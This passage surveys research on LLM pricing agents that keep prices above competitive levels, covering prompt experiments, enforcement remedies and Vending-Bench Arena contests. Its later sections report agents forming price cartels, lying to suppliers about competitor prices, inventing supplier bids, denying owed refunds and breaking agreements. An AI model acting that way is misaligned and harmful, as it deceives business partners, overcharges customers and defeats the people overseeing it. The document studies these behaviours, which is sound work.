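Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each prefix and averaged the last 50 rounds. They varied the currency by multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, then converted the results back to a common scale. Under P2 the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6 per firm, both about halfway between the Nash and monopoly figures. Under P1 prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. Some P1 agents charged more than a monopolist would, so both firms would have earned more by lowering their prices.

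P2 includes the fact that lower prices bring more sales, which P1 omits. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers asked fresh agents with each prefix whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales. Both kinds answered yes in 20 of 20 trials, so the P1 agents had the fact available but made less use of it.

Another variant told agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price across 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as under P2. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, since a rational agent should collude less as it grows less patient. But this instruction wouldn't necessarily make a rational agent collude less, because agents need a discount factor of only about 0.39 to keep prices up, and an agent can prefer earlier profit and still be far more patient than that. The plans written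 under this prompt were also 1.7 times as likely as the P2 plans to mention price wars, perhaps because any talk of the future makes a model consider it.

The main findings held when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm sold a better product. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents of this design can keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer.

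In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment, originally run with GPT-4, using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, set to high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would each have earned about 32.5, so the agents can't all have settled on that price. Some must have charged well above or below it, or charged different prices from their rivals. The newer model's agents still raise prices above the competitive level, but they seem to earn less of the available profit than GPT-4's did with the same prompt.

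*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) independently repeated the experiment with the same prompts and market but a different company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, and 76% of the P1 runs ended above the Nash price, though only about 5% went above the monopoly price. Under P2, the average price fell below the Nash price. The study therefore reproduced the difference between the prompts but not the claim that both produce supracompetitive prices.

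### Low bids in auctions

Fish and colleagues also tried a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both value at v. In a single auction, the equilibrium is for both to bid v and make no profit, because if either bids less, the other can profit by bidding slightly more. If both instead bid close to zero and a coin toss settles each tie, each earns about v/2 per auction on average.

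One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often. Each prompt had 12 runs. Agents given the first reminder often bid well below v and averaged a profit of 0.115v, a little under a quarter of what perfect coordination would bring. Agents given the second reminder bid about v and made 0.006v. This is weaker evidence of an unprompted tendency than the pricing results are, because the low bids appeared only when the prompt included the reminder about lower payments.

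### Putting a sentence into an agent's plans

The agents' plans suggest that they may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. They sorted these by meaning, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and gives similar sentences similar lists. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding a price war rather than starting one, and 60% of those came from P1 agents.

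This is only a correlation. Since a program can be stopped, altered and restarted, though, the researchers could test the link directly, using a method they call implantation:

1. They chose three sentences from P1 plans, such as one that begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
2. They reset a finished run to the start of one of its early rounds, from round 2 to round 13.
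3. They replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences and emptied its insights file, in case the old insights contradicted the new plan.
4. They let the agent choose a price, and compared it with the price that the agent had set in that round of the original run.

Three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 rounds give 3,024 comparisons. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. The rise was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents. Fish and colleagues read this difference as a sign that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars and had less room to raise prices.

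The test changed the plan and emptied the insights file at the same time, so the empty file might have raised prices whatever the new plan said. A second test largely resolves this. It implanted four sentences about undercutting in the same rounds, again with an empty insights file, and prices fell by 0.038. Both tests emptied the file, so that can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The difference of 0.077 between the two results is a better measure of the sentences' effect than either result alone.

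So an agent's written plan affects its price, and a plan to avoid a price war raises it, which is more than most studies of model reasoning establish. But the test doesn't show that such plans account for most of the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents reached. The effect is small compared with that gap, and the test covered a single decision early in the run, while the main results come from rounds 251 to 300. The agents also wrote about price wars in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 sentences.

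When Fish and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by meaning, the group most typical of P1 was about keeping the price within a range that had been profitable so far, and the group most typical of P2 was about undercutting. This is consistent with fear of a price war, but also with too little experimentation. An agent that earns a steady profit at 1.90 and rarely experiments may never discover that 1.66 would earn more. P2 includes an instruction to experiment and a mention of undercutting, so it would lower prices under either explanation.

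### Do the agents punish price cuts?

If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, it matters whether retaliation would actually come. Fish and colleagues looked for it with a regression, a statistical estimate of how each price depends on the prices of the round before:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + d × rival's last price + random error.

The regression gives each firm in each run its own constant, so a run in which both firms happen to charge high prices doesn't by itself create a link between their prices. It excludes the first 100 rounds and uses 2,100 observations for each prompt. The estimates of γ are 0.484 under P1 and 0.280 under P2, and those of d are 0.103 and 0.022. A positive d means agents follow their rival's price up and down, which looks like reward and punishment. A positive γ means the response fades over several rounds instead of vanishing at once. Both coefficients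 are larger under P1, the prompt with the higher prices. The P2 estimate of d is only marginally significant.

The estimated responses are too small to deter a seller who understands the market from undercutting. The firm in the table that cuts its price by 26 cents for one round gains 7.42. According to the P1 estimates, its rival's price falls by 2.7 cents in the next round, 1.3 in the one after, and so on. These reductions cost the undercutter about 2.6 in total, so the cut is still profitable. However, the estimates mostly reflect small everyday price changes, and an agent might react more strongly to a large cut.

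In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) point out a more basic problem with the inference. Even a firm with no interest in punishing anyone lowers its price when its rival does, because its own most profitable price has fallen. In the worked example, the best reply to a rival at 1.925 is 1.66, and the best reply to a rival at 1.66 is about 1.55, so a seller that considered only the current round would follow a 26-cent cut with one of about 11 cents. Tran and Yu calculate that such a seller would match 0.29 to 0.44 of any cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. The regression's 0.103 is below that range.

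One proposed test adapts the test that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning. The experimenter copies a running market, forces one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compares its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. Where possible, both versions use the same random numbers, so that any difference comes from the cut. The rival's response counts as punishment if it is stronger than that of a seller considering only current profit, and if the cut is unprofitable for the agent that made it.

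In this test, with the prompts and market of Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut. Cutting brought no clear gain or loss. Tran and Yu therefore count GPT-5.2 as punishing, the only one of nine prompted pricing models they classify that way. But they ran just eight markets with it, and only two of those looked like a cartel. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered its price by 0.23 per unit of the cut, less than a seller that wasn't trying to punish would. Its prices also shifted when the researchers changed the currency unit, which suggests it was partly anchoring on the numbers in its prompt.

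Whether this behaviour counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues say algorithms collude if they produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed, and their agents clearly meet this broad definition. Tran and Yu, like Calvano and colleagues, also require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes cutting prices unprofitable. The evidence that GPT-4 agents meet this stricter definition is incomplete, because there is better evidence that they avoid price wars than that they would wage one. There is direct evidence that GPT-5.2 agents retaliate, but it comes from a small number of runs.

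Customers pay the same high prices whether or not the agents meet the stricter definition of collusion, but the definition helps predict how long those prices would last. If agents keep prices up only because they haven't explored enough, a more capable model or a prompt that encourages more experimentation could bring prices down. Agents that correctly expect rivals to retaliate against a price cut have a reason to keep prices high.

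### What training contributed

None of these experiments explains where the aversion to price wars comes from. GPT-4 had no practice in this market, so the tendency must have come from its training or from its reasoning about the prompt and the price record. Fish and colleagues leave the question open because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents in its training data. They suggest that models may have learned how collusion works from public writing about antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own. If so, future models could also learn from new cases against AI cartels.

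Ordinary business advice is another possible source of this behaviour. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others overestimated what undercutting would earn. A model that had learned from competent pricing advice might avoid price wars even if it had learned nothing about cartels.

Later training, in which developers reward answers that people like, doesn't seem to have removed the tendency, though it did teach the model to reject collusion when asked about it. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant into colluding with other sellers. It said no and called such arrangements unethical and, in many jurisdictions, illegal. That answer would not have warned a merchant about the prices the model would go on to set when given a prompt like P1.

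## What makes price collusion appear or break down

In the main experiment of Fish and colleagues, both sellers ran on the same model, with the same prompt and the same view of the market. Competing firms are rarely that similar, so in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same two-seller market but made the agents differ in one respect at a time. The Nash price in this market is 1.47, and a single owner would charge 1.93. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model, with ten runs per condition. Each run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or otherwise at round 1,000.

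### Unequal patience and unequal data

When the prompt gave both agents a discount factor of 0.95, they settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the Nash price. When it gave both a discount factor of zero, so that only the current round counted, they settled at 1.47. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one settled at 1.62, 10% above the Nash price.

The punishment condition has to hold for every seller, so one short-sighted seller should be enough to undo collusion and bring the price all the way down to 1.47. But in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. By the demand formula, the short-sighted agent's best reply to 1.65 was about 1.55, though charging 1.60 earned it only 1% less. That small difference may partly explain why prices stayed above 1.47, even if the two agents had no understanding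 between them.

In another condition, one agent could no longer see its rival's past prices, and the lift fell to 7%. A price cut brings punishment only if the rival notices it. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the high price can last when

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)],

where D is the profit from undercutting once, C the profit at the high price and N the Nash profit. At the monopoly price these are 41.17, 33.75 and 22.29. The threshold is then 0.39 if the rival always notices, 0.56 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten.

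The agent with less data could still see its own sales, so it could have detected a rival's undercutting when they dropped. Instead it held its price at 1.60 while the better-informed agent learned to charge 1.55. The result therefore depends partly on how well the model uses its own sales figures.

Keppo and colleagues repeated these conditions with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31, while unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00 and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. They read this as the same pattern, but all three prices are above the 1.93 that a single owner would charge. At 2.31, the two sellers lose so many customers that they earn 23.9 each, barely more than the Nash profit. At 2.00, they earn 33.3 each, almost the monopoly profit. With this model, unequal patience therefore moved the agents closer to the price that maximizes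 their joint profit.

### More sellers

Adding sellers looks like the clearest way to break collusion, because the reported lift drops to 3% with five. However, Keppo and colleagues measured every lift against the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, and the Nash price itself falls as sellers join. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives benchmarks of 1.33 and 2.05 for the same market with four sellers. The same formulas give the figures for three and five:

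| Sellers | Nash price | Single owner's price | Agents' price | Lift over 1.47 | Lift over the correct Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a single owner of all three firms would charge, although they may have chosen it because it is a round number. Four agents took 542 rounds on average to settle on a common price, compared with 195 for two. Five agents never settled on one, but their customers still paid well above the competitive level. The figure for five is the lowest price offered in the last round, so the average was higher.

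More sellers make undercutting more tempting. With four, a seller that undercuts three rivals charging 2.05 can raise its profit from 20.1 to 35.5 for one round. This raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.39 to 0.56. That is still far below 0.95, so four patient agents can in theory keep colluding, and Lee found that some models do.

### Different models in one market

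Lee filled four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four providers, set to do as little reasoning as possible, and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%, and four DeepSeek agents earned 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 Nano earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

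Mixing the models didn't lower collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude started with lower prices and lowered them when its rivals did. Only the market with one agent of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

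Keppo and colleagues also found that a difference in model size had little effect on the price. Their 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter version settled at 1.78, though this took 458 rounds. They describe the larger agent as a leader and the smaller one as a follower. In one run, the larger agent held its price near 1.82 for most of the first 344 rounds, while the smaller agent's price varied more and averaged 1.89. The smaller agent gradually took the steady price as its reference point and settled between 1.80 and 1.85. A predictable seller can thus help sellers who can't talk to each other settle on a common price.

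The larger agent then cut its own price to 1.75. With its follower at 1.80, it would earn 34.3 a round and the follower 30.0. Leading was less rewarding in Lee's markets, where Gemini opened with the highest price and the other models settled a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Although Gemini did the most to raise the price, it earned less in mixed markets than Claude, and DeepSeek earned the most.

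Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program was more disruptive, and prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues say this "disrupts collusion entirely", which is too strong, because when the Q-learning program kept learning, even the lower of the two final prices was on average 8% above the Nash price. This was slightly more than the increase with unequal data.

### What each agent sees

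A firm also decides how its agent receives information and how it sets prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* gives each set-up a three-part code:

- **P or D:** the agent names one price (a "point"), or it assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices (a "distribution") and software draws from them.
- **R or S:** the agent reads the raw record of past rounds, or a summary of how each price has performed.
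- **A number:** how many rounds pass between decisions.

A P-R-1 agent is close to the design of Fish and colleagues. It sets one price every round, using a raw record that includes the rival's prices. A D-S-25 agent reads a summary of its own results, can't see the rival's prices, and updates its probabilities every 25 rounds. D-S-25 needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm selling cheap goods might choose it to save money.

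The main market in this study is harsher than the two-seller market above. The products are identical, each unit costs 0.10, and all 1,000 customers buy from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 0.36. Prices move in steps of 0.013. If both sellers price k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k, while one that undercuts the other by a step earns 13(k − 1). Undercutting is more profitable whenever k is greater than 2, so competition should push the price down to 0.126 or less.

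Two P-R-1 agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. With two D-S-25 agents, customers received 95%.

To find out which part of the set-up mattered, the researchers returned to the market in which products differ slightly and changed the P-R-1 design piece by piece, with five runs per version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw record with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the Nash price. Under the full D-S-50 set-up, that amount was only 13% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. D-S-50 used the same profit-first instructions as P-R-1 (Fish and colleagues' P1), so the wording of the goal can't explain the drop.

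Agents also discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war, in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had raw records and visible rivals, but in only 3% to 6% when they had summaries and hidden prices. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in their bidding game, even though their prompt recommended cooperation. Larger groups approached the best joint outcome only when agents could see each other's individual bids rather than just the total.

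### Against standard learning algorithms

Sellers will adopt language-model agents only if the agents earn more than existing software. The same study therefore matched D-S-25 against four standard learning algorithms, which adjust their prices by fixed statistical rules. Over 2,000 rounds, D-S-25 earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by charging less than opponents that were still experimenting. When such algorithms play only one another, most pairings end with prices near cost, but this can take millions of rounds.

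The advantage disappeared against faster opponents. An algorithm called coin betting, which also uses the rival's price, kept its own price a step or two below that of a P-R-1 agent and took 71% of the profit.

In another run, P-R-1 competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Because a tie splits the customers, the rule still made a sale and raised its price again, and the agent followed. Both prices reached the 0.36 ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. A single language-model agent can therefore bring a much simpler program to the monopoly price.

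### Anchor and harvest

When two language-model agents have different set-ups, one may hold a high price while the other repeatedly undercuts it. The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". They paired P-R-1 with D-S-1, which sets probabilities from a summary every round, and let each see the other's prices. After about 45 rounds, P-R-1 kept its price at the ceiling. In the last 100 rounds, D-S-1 matched that price about two-thirds of the time and charged one step less in the other rounds, winning every customer in those rounds. D-S-1 earned 66% of the profit, and customers still paid 0.356 on average.

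Hiding the P-R-1 agent's prices from D-S-1 made prices cycle. D-S-1 found that high prices were selling and raised its own lower price toward them. P-R-1 then briefly cut its price to win back customers before returning to the top. The average price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level, and D-S-1 earned 71% of the profit. Hiding prices helped customers less here than when every agent had the same restricted view.

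These are single runs, and the ones with more sellers show how much the outcome can depend on the path a market happens to take. Three P-R-1 agents kept raising and undercutting the price and averaged 0.26 in the final rounds. Four P-R-1 agents reached the ceiling in round 74 and stayed there. But groups of three that mixed P-R-1 and D-S-1 agents ended at or near the competitive price.

### Choosing quantities and dividing markets

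In some industries, firms mainly decide how much to produce, and the price then adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) studied two firms that each sell two goods. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity. Firm 1 can make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and Firm 2's costs are reversed.

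In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm sells 46.7 units of the good it makes more cheaply and 26.7 of the other, both at a price of 63.3, and earns 1,444. If each firm instead sells only the good it makes more cheaply, it can limit output to 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800. A firm that re-entered its rival's market would gain 200 for one round. If the rival then returned to Nash quantities permanently, the firm would earn 356 less in every later round, so this division of the market can last at any discount factor above 0.36.

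In a run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped selling its more expensive good, and the benefit to customers fell to 73% of its Nash level. Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market they had left, and infer that the agents understood the threat of retaliation. The agents may instead have stayed out because they never found out what they could earn by selling the good again.

Ordinary competition also explains some of the specialisation, since each firm already sells 64% of its cheaper good in the Nash equilibrium. The agents still divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50, which is stronger evidence of collusion because the Nash shares in that run are about 51% and 49%.

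Dividing a market doesn't always raise prices. Of the six models tested, many divided the goods, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in the original version of this experiment often sold about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each good on sale, the price is 57.5, below the Nash price.

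In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms kept prices above the competitive level, although they would have come within 1% of the Nash equilibrium in six steps if each had made its best reply to the others. The paper treats this as evidence of intentional collusion, partly because the agents made nearly perfect investment decisions. But an agent could easily invest well and still choose the wrong quantity, because the best investment was the same whatever its rivals did, while the best quantity depended on them.

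### Remedies that researchers have tested

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard two-seller market, with seven runs each. These are the results for the high-price prompt, P1:

| Remedy | Average price | Position between Nash (0) and monopoly (1) | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
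| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. It changed nothing else.

Under the damages rule, software kept a running total of each firm's overcharges, multiplied it by a detection probability, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The probability rose when prices stayed high for 25 rounds. Two sellers holding a price of 1.73 would lose about 5 of their 31 in profit. At the monopoly price they would lose about 16 of 34, leaving them worse off than at the Nash price. The pair's most profitable steady price would be roughly 1.65, so the agents set prices lower than the rule alone would explain. Nobody had told them about the rule, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they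 had noticed a regulator. They may have concluded only that high prices earned them less.

The third seller chose random prices between 1.43 and 1.52, so it wasn't especially aggressive. The two agents still priced below the new Nash price of 1.39. Any extra competitor takes customers and lowers the Nash price, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in prices came from disrupting collusion.

Instructions alone have had mixed effects. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the unit cost of 1. Two sellers at that price earn about a tenth of their normal competitive profit, so few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. But when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave agents in the two-good Cournot market a written ban on collusion, they found no reliable improvement. The studies used different models,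 markets and wording, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had more success with enforcement. Their software monitored for signs of market division and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, with a way to regain good standing. The design follows the condition pS ≥ Δπ, meaning that the chance of a sanction (p) times its cost (S) should be at least the extra profit from colluding (Δπ). In the example above, the extra profit is 356 a round, so a sanction applied half the time has to cost at least 711.

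Across 90 runs per condition, severe market division fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The average score on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.1 to 1.8. That scale measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, so it doesn't directly show whether customers paid less.

Reading the agents' reasoning is a weaker safeguard. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that the one whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the Nash price.

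### How fragile is it?

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when an agent couldn't see its rival's prices or was told to ignore the future, but using different models made much less difference. Even the lower prices were usually above the competitive level, and with GPT-5-mini they were above the monopoly level. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that collusion is fragile because it depends on similarities that competing firms seldom have.

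Firms also choose many of these conditions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically rewriting the agents' prompts made high prices more stable, and the strategies carried over to markets that weren't used in the optimisation. A firm that tunes its agent for profit could remove the accidental differences that now keep prices down.

The high prices seldom rest on a credible threat, which weakens the case for robustness. Tran and Yu attribute most cartel-like results from prompted models to fixed habits rather than to punishment. A rival could exploit such habits, but that doesn't necessarily bring prices down. The D-S-1 agent, for example, took most of the profit at prices just below the ceiling. On balance, high prices appear easily and in many kinds of market, but their level depends on the model, the prompt and above all the information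 each agent gets.

### Which real markets are similar

Petrol stations and online shops post prices where rivals can see them, so they most resemble the experiments with visible prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits their own finding that an LLM agent and a Q-learning program struggle to coordinate, although the petrol study doesn't show what either station's software was doing.

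The experiment with unequal data is closer to grocery retail, where some firms pay for detailed figures on competitors' prices and others buy only category averages. It also bears on rental housing, where a US settlement with RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, targeted the use of competitors' private data. That parallel is loose, because the experiment took public prices away from one seller, while the RealPage case concerned information that landlords wouldn't normally see.

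The quantity games are a better match for crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity, where earlier research found Cournot-like competition, according to Lin and colleagues. But those markets have more firms, uncertain demand and physical limits on output, and none of the quantity experiments here combined all three.

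## Cartels and secret deals when agents can communicate

Sellers that can only watch one another's prices may take a long time to settle on a common one. In Keppo and colleagues' markets without communication, groups of five never did. An agent that can send messages can propose a minimum price in one line. It can also propose who serves which customers, or warn how it will respond to anyone who sells for less. Collusion is explicit when sellers agree to keep prices high or divide a market, and tacit when they do so without an agreement.

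Each seller can still cheat. Suppose n sellers offer the same product and the cheapest takes every customer. If all of them charge the agreed price, each earns an equal share of the total profit Π. A seller that charges a cent less takes almost all of Π for one round. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, nobody earns anything afterwards. Putting T = Π, R = Π/n and P = 0 into the punishment condition for repeated games gives

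δ ≥ (Π − Π/n) / (Π − 0) = 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor δ must therefore be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. Messages don't appear in the formula, so they can help sellers reach a high-price equilibrium but can't create one.

### A price floor by round three

The competing sellers in Anthropic's market had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent opened the private channel by proposing both to hold prices up and to divide customers. It wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches".

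The agents also matched prices to the penny when they had only a public board to watch. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. Collusion would keep that price further above cost, but Anthropic's description of the experiment doesn't give the margin.

Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In a programming project, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. If sellers reason alike, a price that one suggests is likely to be acceptable to the others. But similarity can also ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same moment and lowered everyone's rewards. Similarity may explain why agents agree so quickly, but it doesn't explain why they agree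 on high prices.

### Cartels in an auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models from 2025 in a more complicated market. Three sellers and three buyers traded over eight rounds. In each round, each seller submitted an ask (a price at which it would sell) and each buyer submitted a bid, without seeing the others' current offers. Software paired asks with bids and set the price of each trade halfway between the two, so an ask of 70 matched with a bid of 93 gave a price of 81.5.

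Under this rule, a seller that raises its ask by 2 gains 1 on the sale, provided it still finds a buyer. A seller with a lower ask may be matched first, but an agreed price floor reduces that risk. Some agents went further and took turns. A GPT-4o agent proposed asking 70 while another seller asked 71, so that it would win the round, then swapping places in the next. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent congratulated the other sellers on raising prices from 66 to 83 and suggested they hold their asks at 85.

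The prompt described the message channel as similar to WhatsApp, told agents that they could stay silent, and contained no hint about coordinating. But it also told each agent that it worked "solely as an execution algorithm" and that risk checks fell outside its mandate. An agent could take that to mean that someone else was responsible for the legality of its trades.

OpenAI's o3 model then read the logs and gave each game an illegality score out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Models that reason at length before answering mostly had higher shares. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 71%, compared with 26% for its ordinary V3 model. Grok 3 Mini was an exception, at 30% despite a high reasoning setting.

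These percentages are based on what agents wrote rather than what buyers paid, so they give almost no indication of how much the cartels cost buyers. The judge, o3, was also a player (it reached 51%), which is another reason for caution. In one game with the maximum score, a DeepSeek R1 agent proposed a price floor of 66 when its cost was 65. A competition lawyer might well object to that message, since an agreement to fix prices can be illegal even if it achieves very little.

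In another version, sellers couldn't message other sellers, so some made deals with buyers. A Claude Opus 4 agent agreed with one buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, which set the price at 52, and it confirmed the arrangement six times. The judge gave this game a 9. The deal is a less obvious case of collusion because buyers and sellers agree on prices all the time, but it defeated the purpose of sealed bids and shut other sellers out of the trade.

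### How Vending-Bench Arena works

The longest record of cartels across model generations comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

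Vending-Bench Arena puts several agent-run vending machines at the same location. Agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score, so they have reason to fix prices and also to cheat on any agreement.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson became interested in misconduct when it appeared in the company's original benchmark, which wasn't built to look for it (AI Engineer, 2026). It interested him because an ordinary business goal can make unacceptable strategies attractive. He compared this to tax fraud, which leaves more money for anyone who gets away with it.

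### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, according to Claude World. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent also avoided paying refunds and lied to suppliers about what competitors charged.

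Its successor, Opus 4.7, again lied to suppliers and denied refunds, and lost an Arena round in April to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. Altman had an obvious interest in the claim, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

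Opus 4.8 seemed to reverse the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the testers found none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct they had seen before. It also made less money, and when it declined to collude, it tended to cite the possible consequences rather than ethics.

The improvement didn't carry over to Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It planned to make one competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. It also told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist.

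Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, which are separate from the Arena. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 43% and 95%, assuming the runs were independent.

### The $2.15 agreement

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) gives a detailed account in Ukrainian. The three vending machines stood on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents wrote to each other under human names, and each knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also report problems to a management address. It always replied that it might or might not act, and it never acted.

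In a case described by Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A one-cent price cut can nearly triple a seller's profit if it wins every customer. At $2.15 the margin is 65 cents, so three sellers that split the customers equally each earn about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that takes everyone at $2.14 earns 64 cents. Opus 5's water sales did drop to zero overnight.

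Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but said it wouldn't report Sol to management because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. In response, Sol complained to management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement and asked for a fine or disqualification.

This was a very mild punishment by the standards of game theory. The formula at the start of this section assumes that rivals respond to cheating by selling at cost, but matching a one-cent cut leaves each seller with a margin of 64 cents instead of 65. Sol kept whatever it had earned in the meantime and lost almost nothing afterwards. Customers also gained almost nothing, because the price stayed 43% above cost even after the trust behind the agreement had collapsed.

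Opus 5 was only briefly the victim, and it broke 11 agreements over the round. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

### Arena balances and single-agent scores

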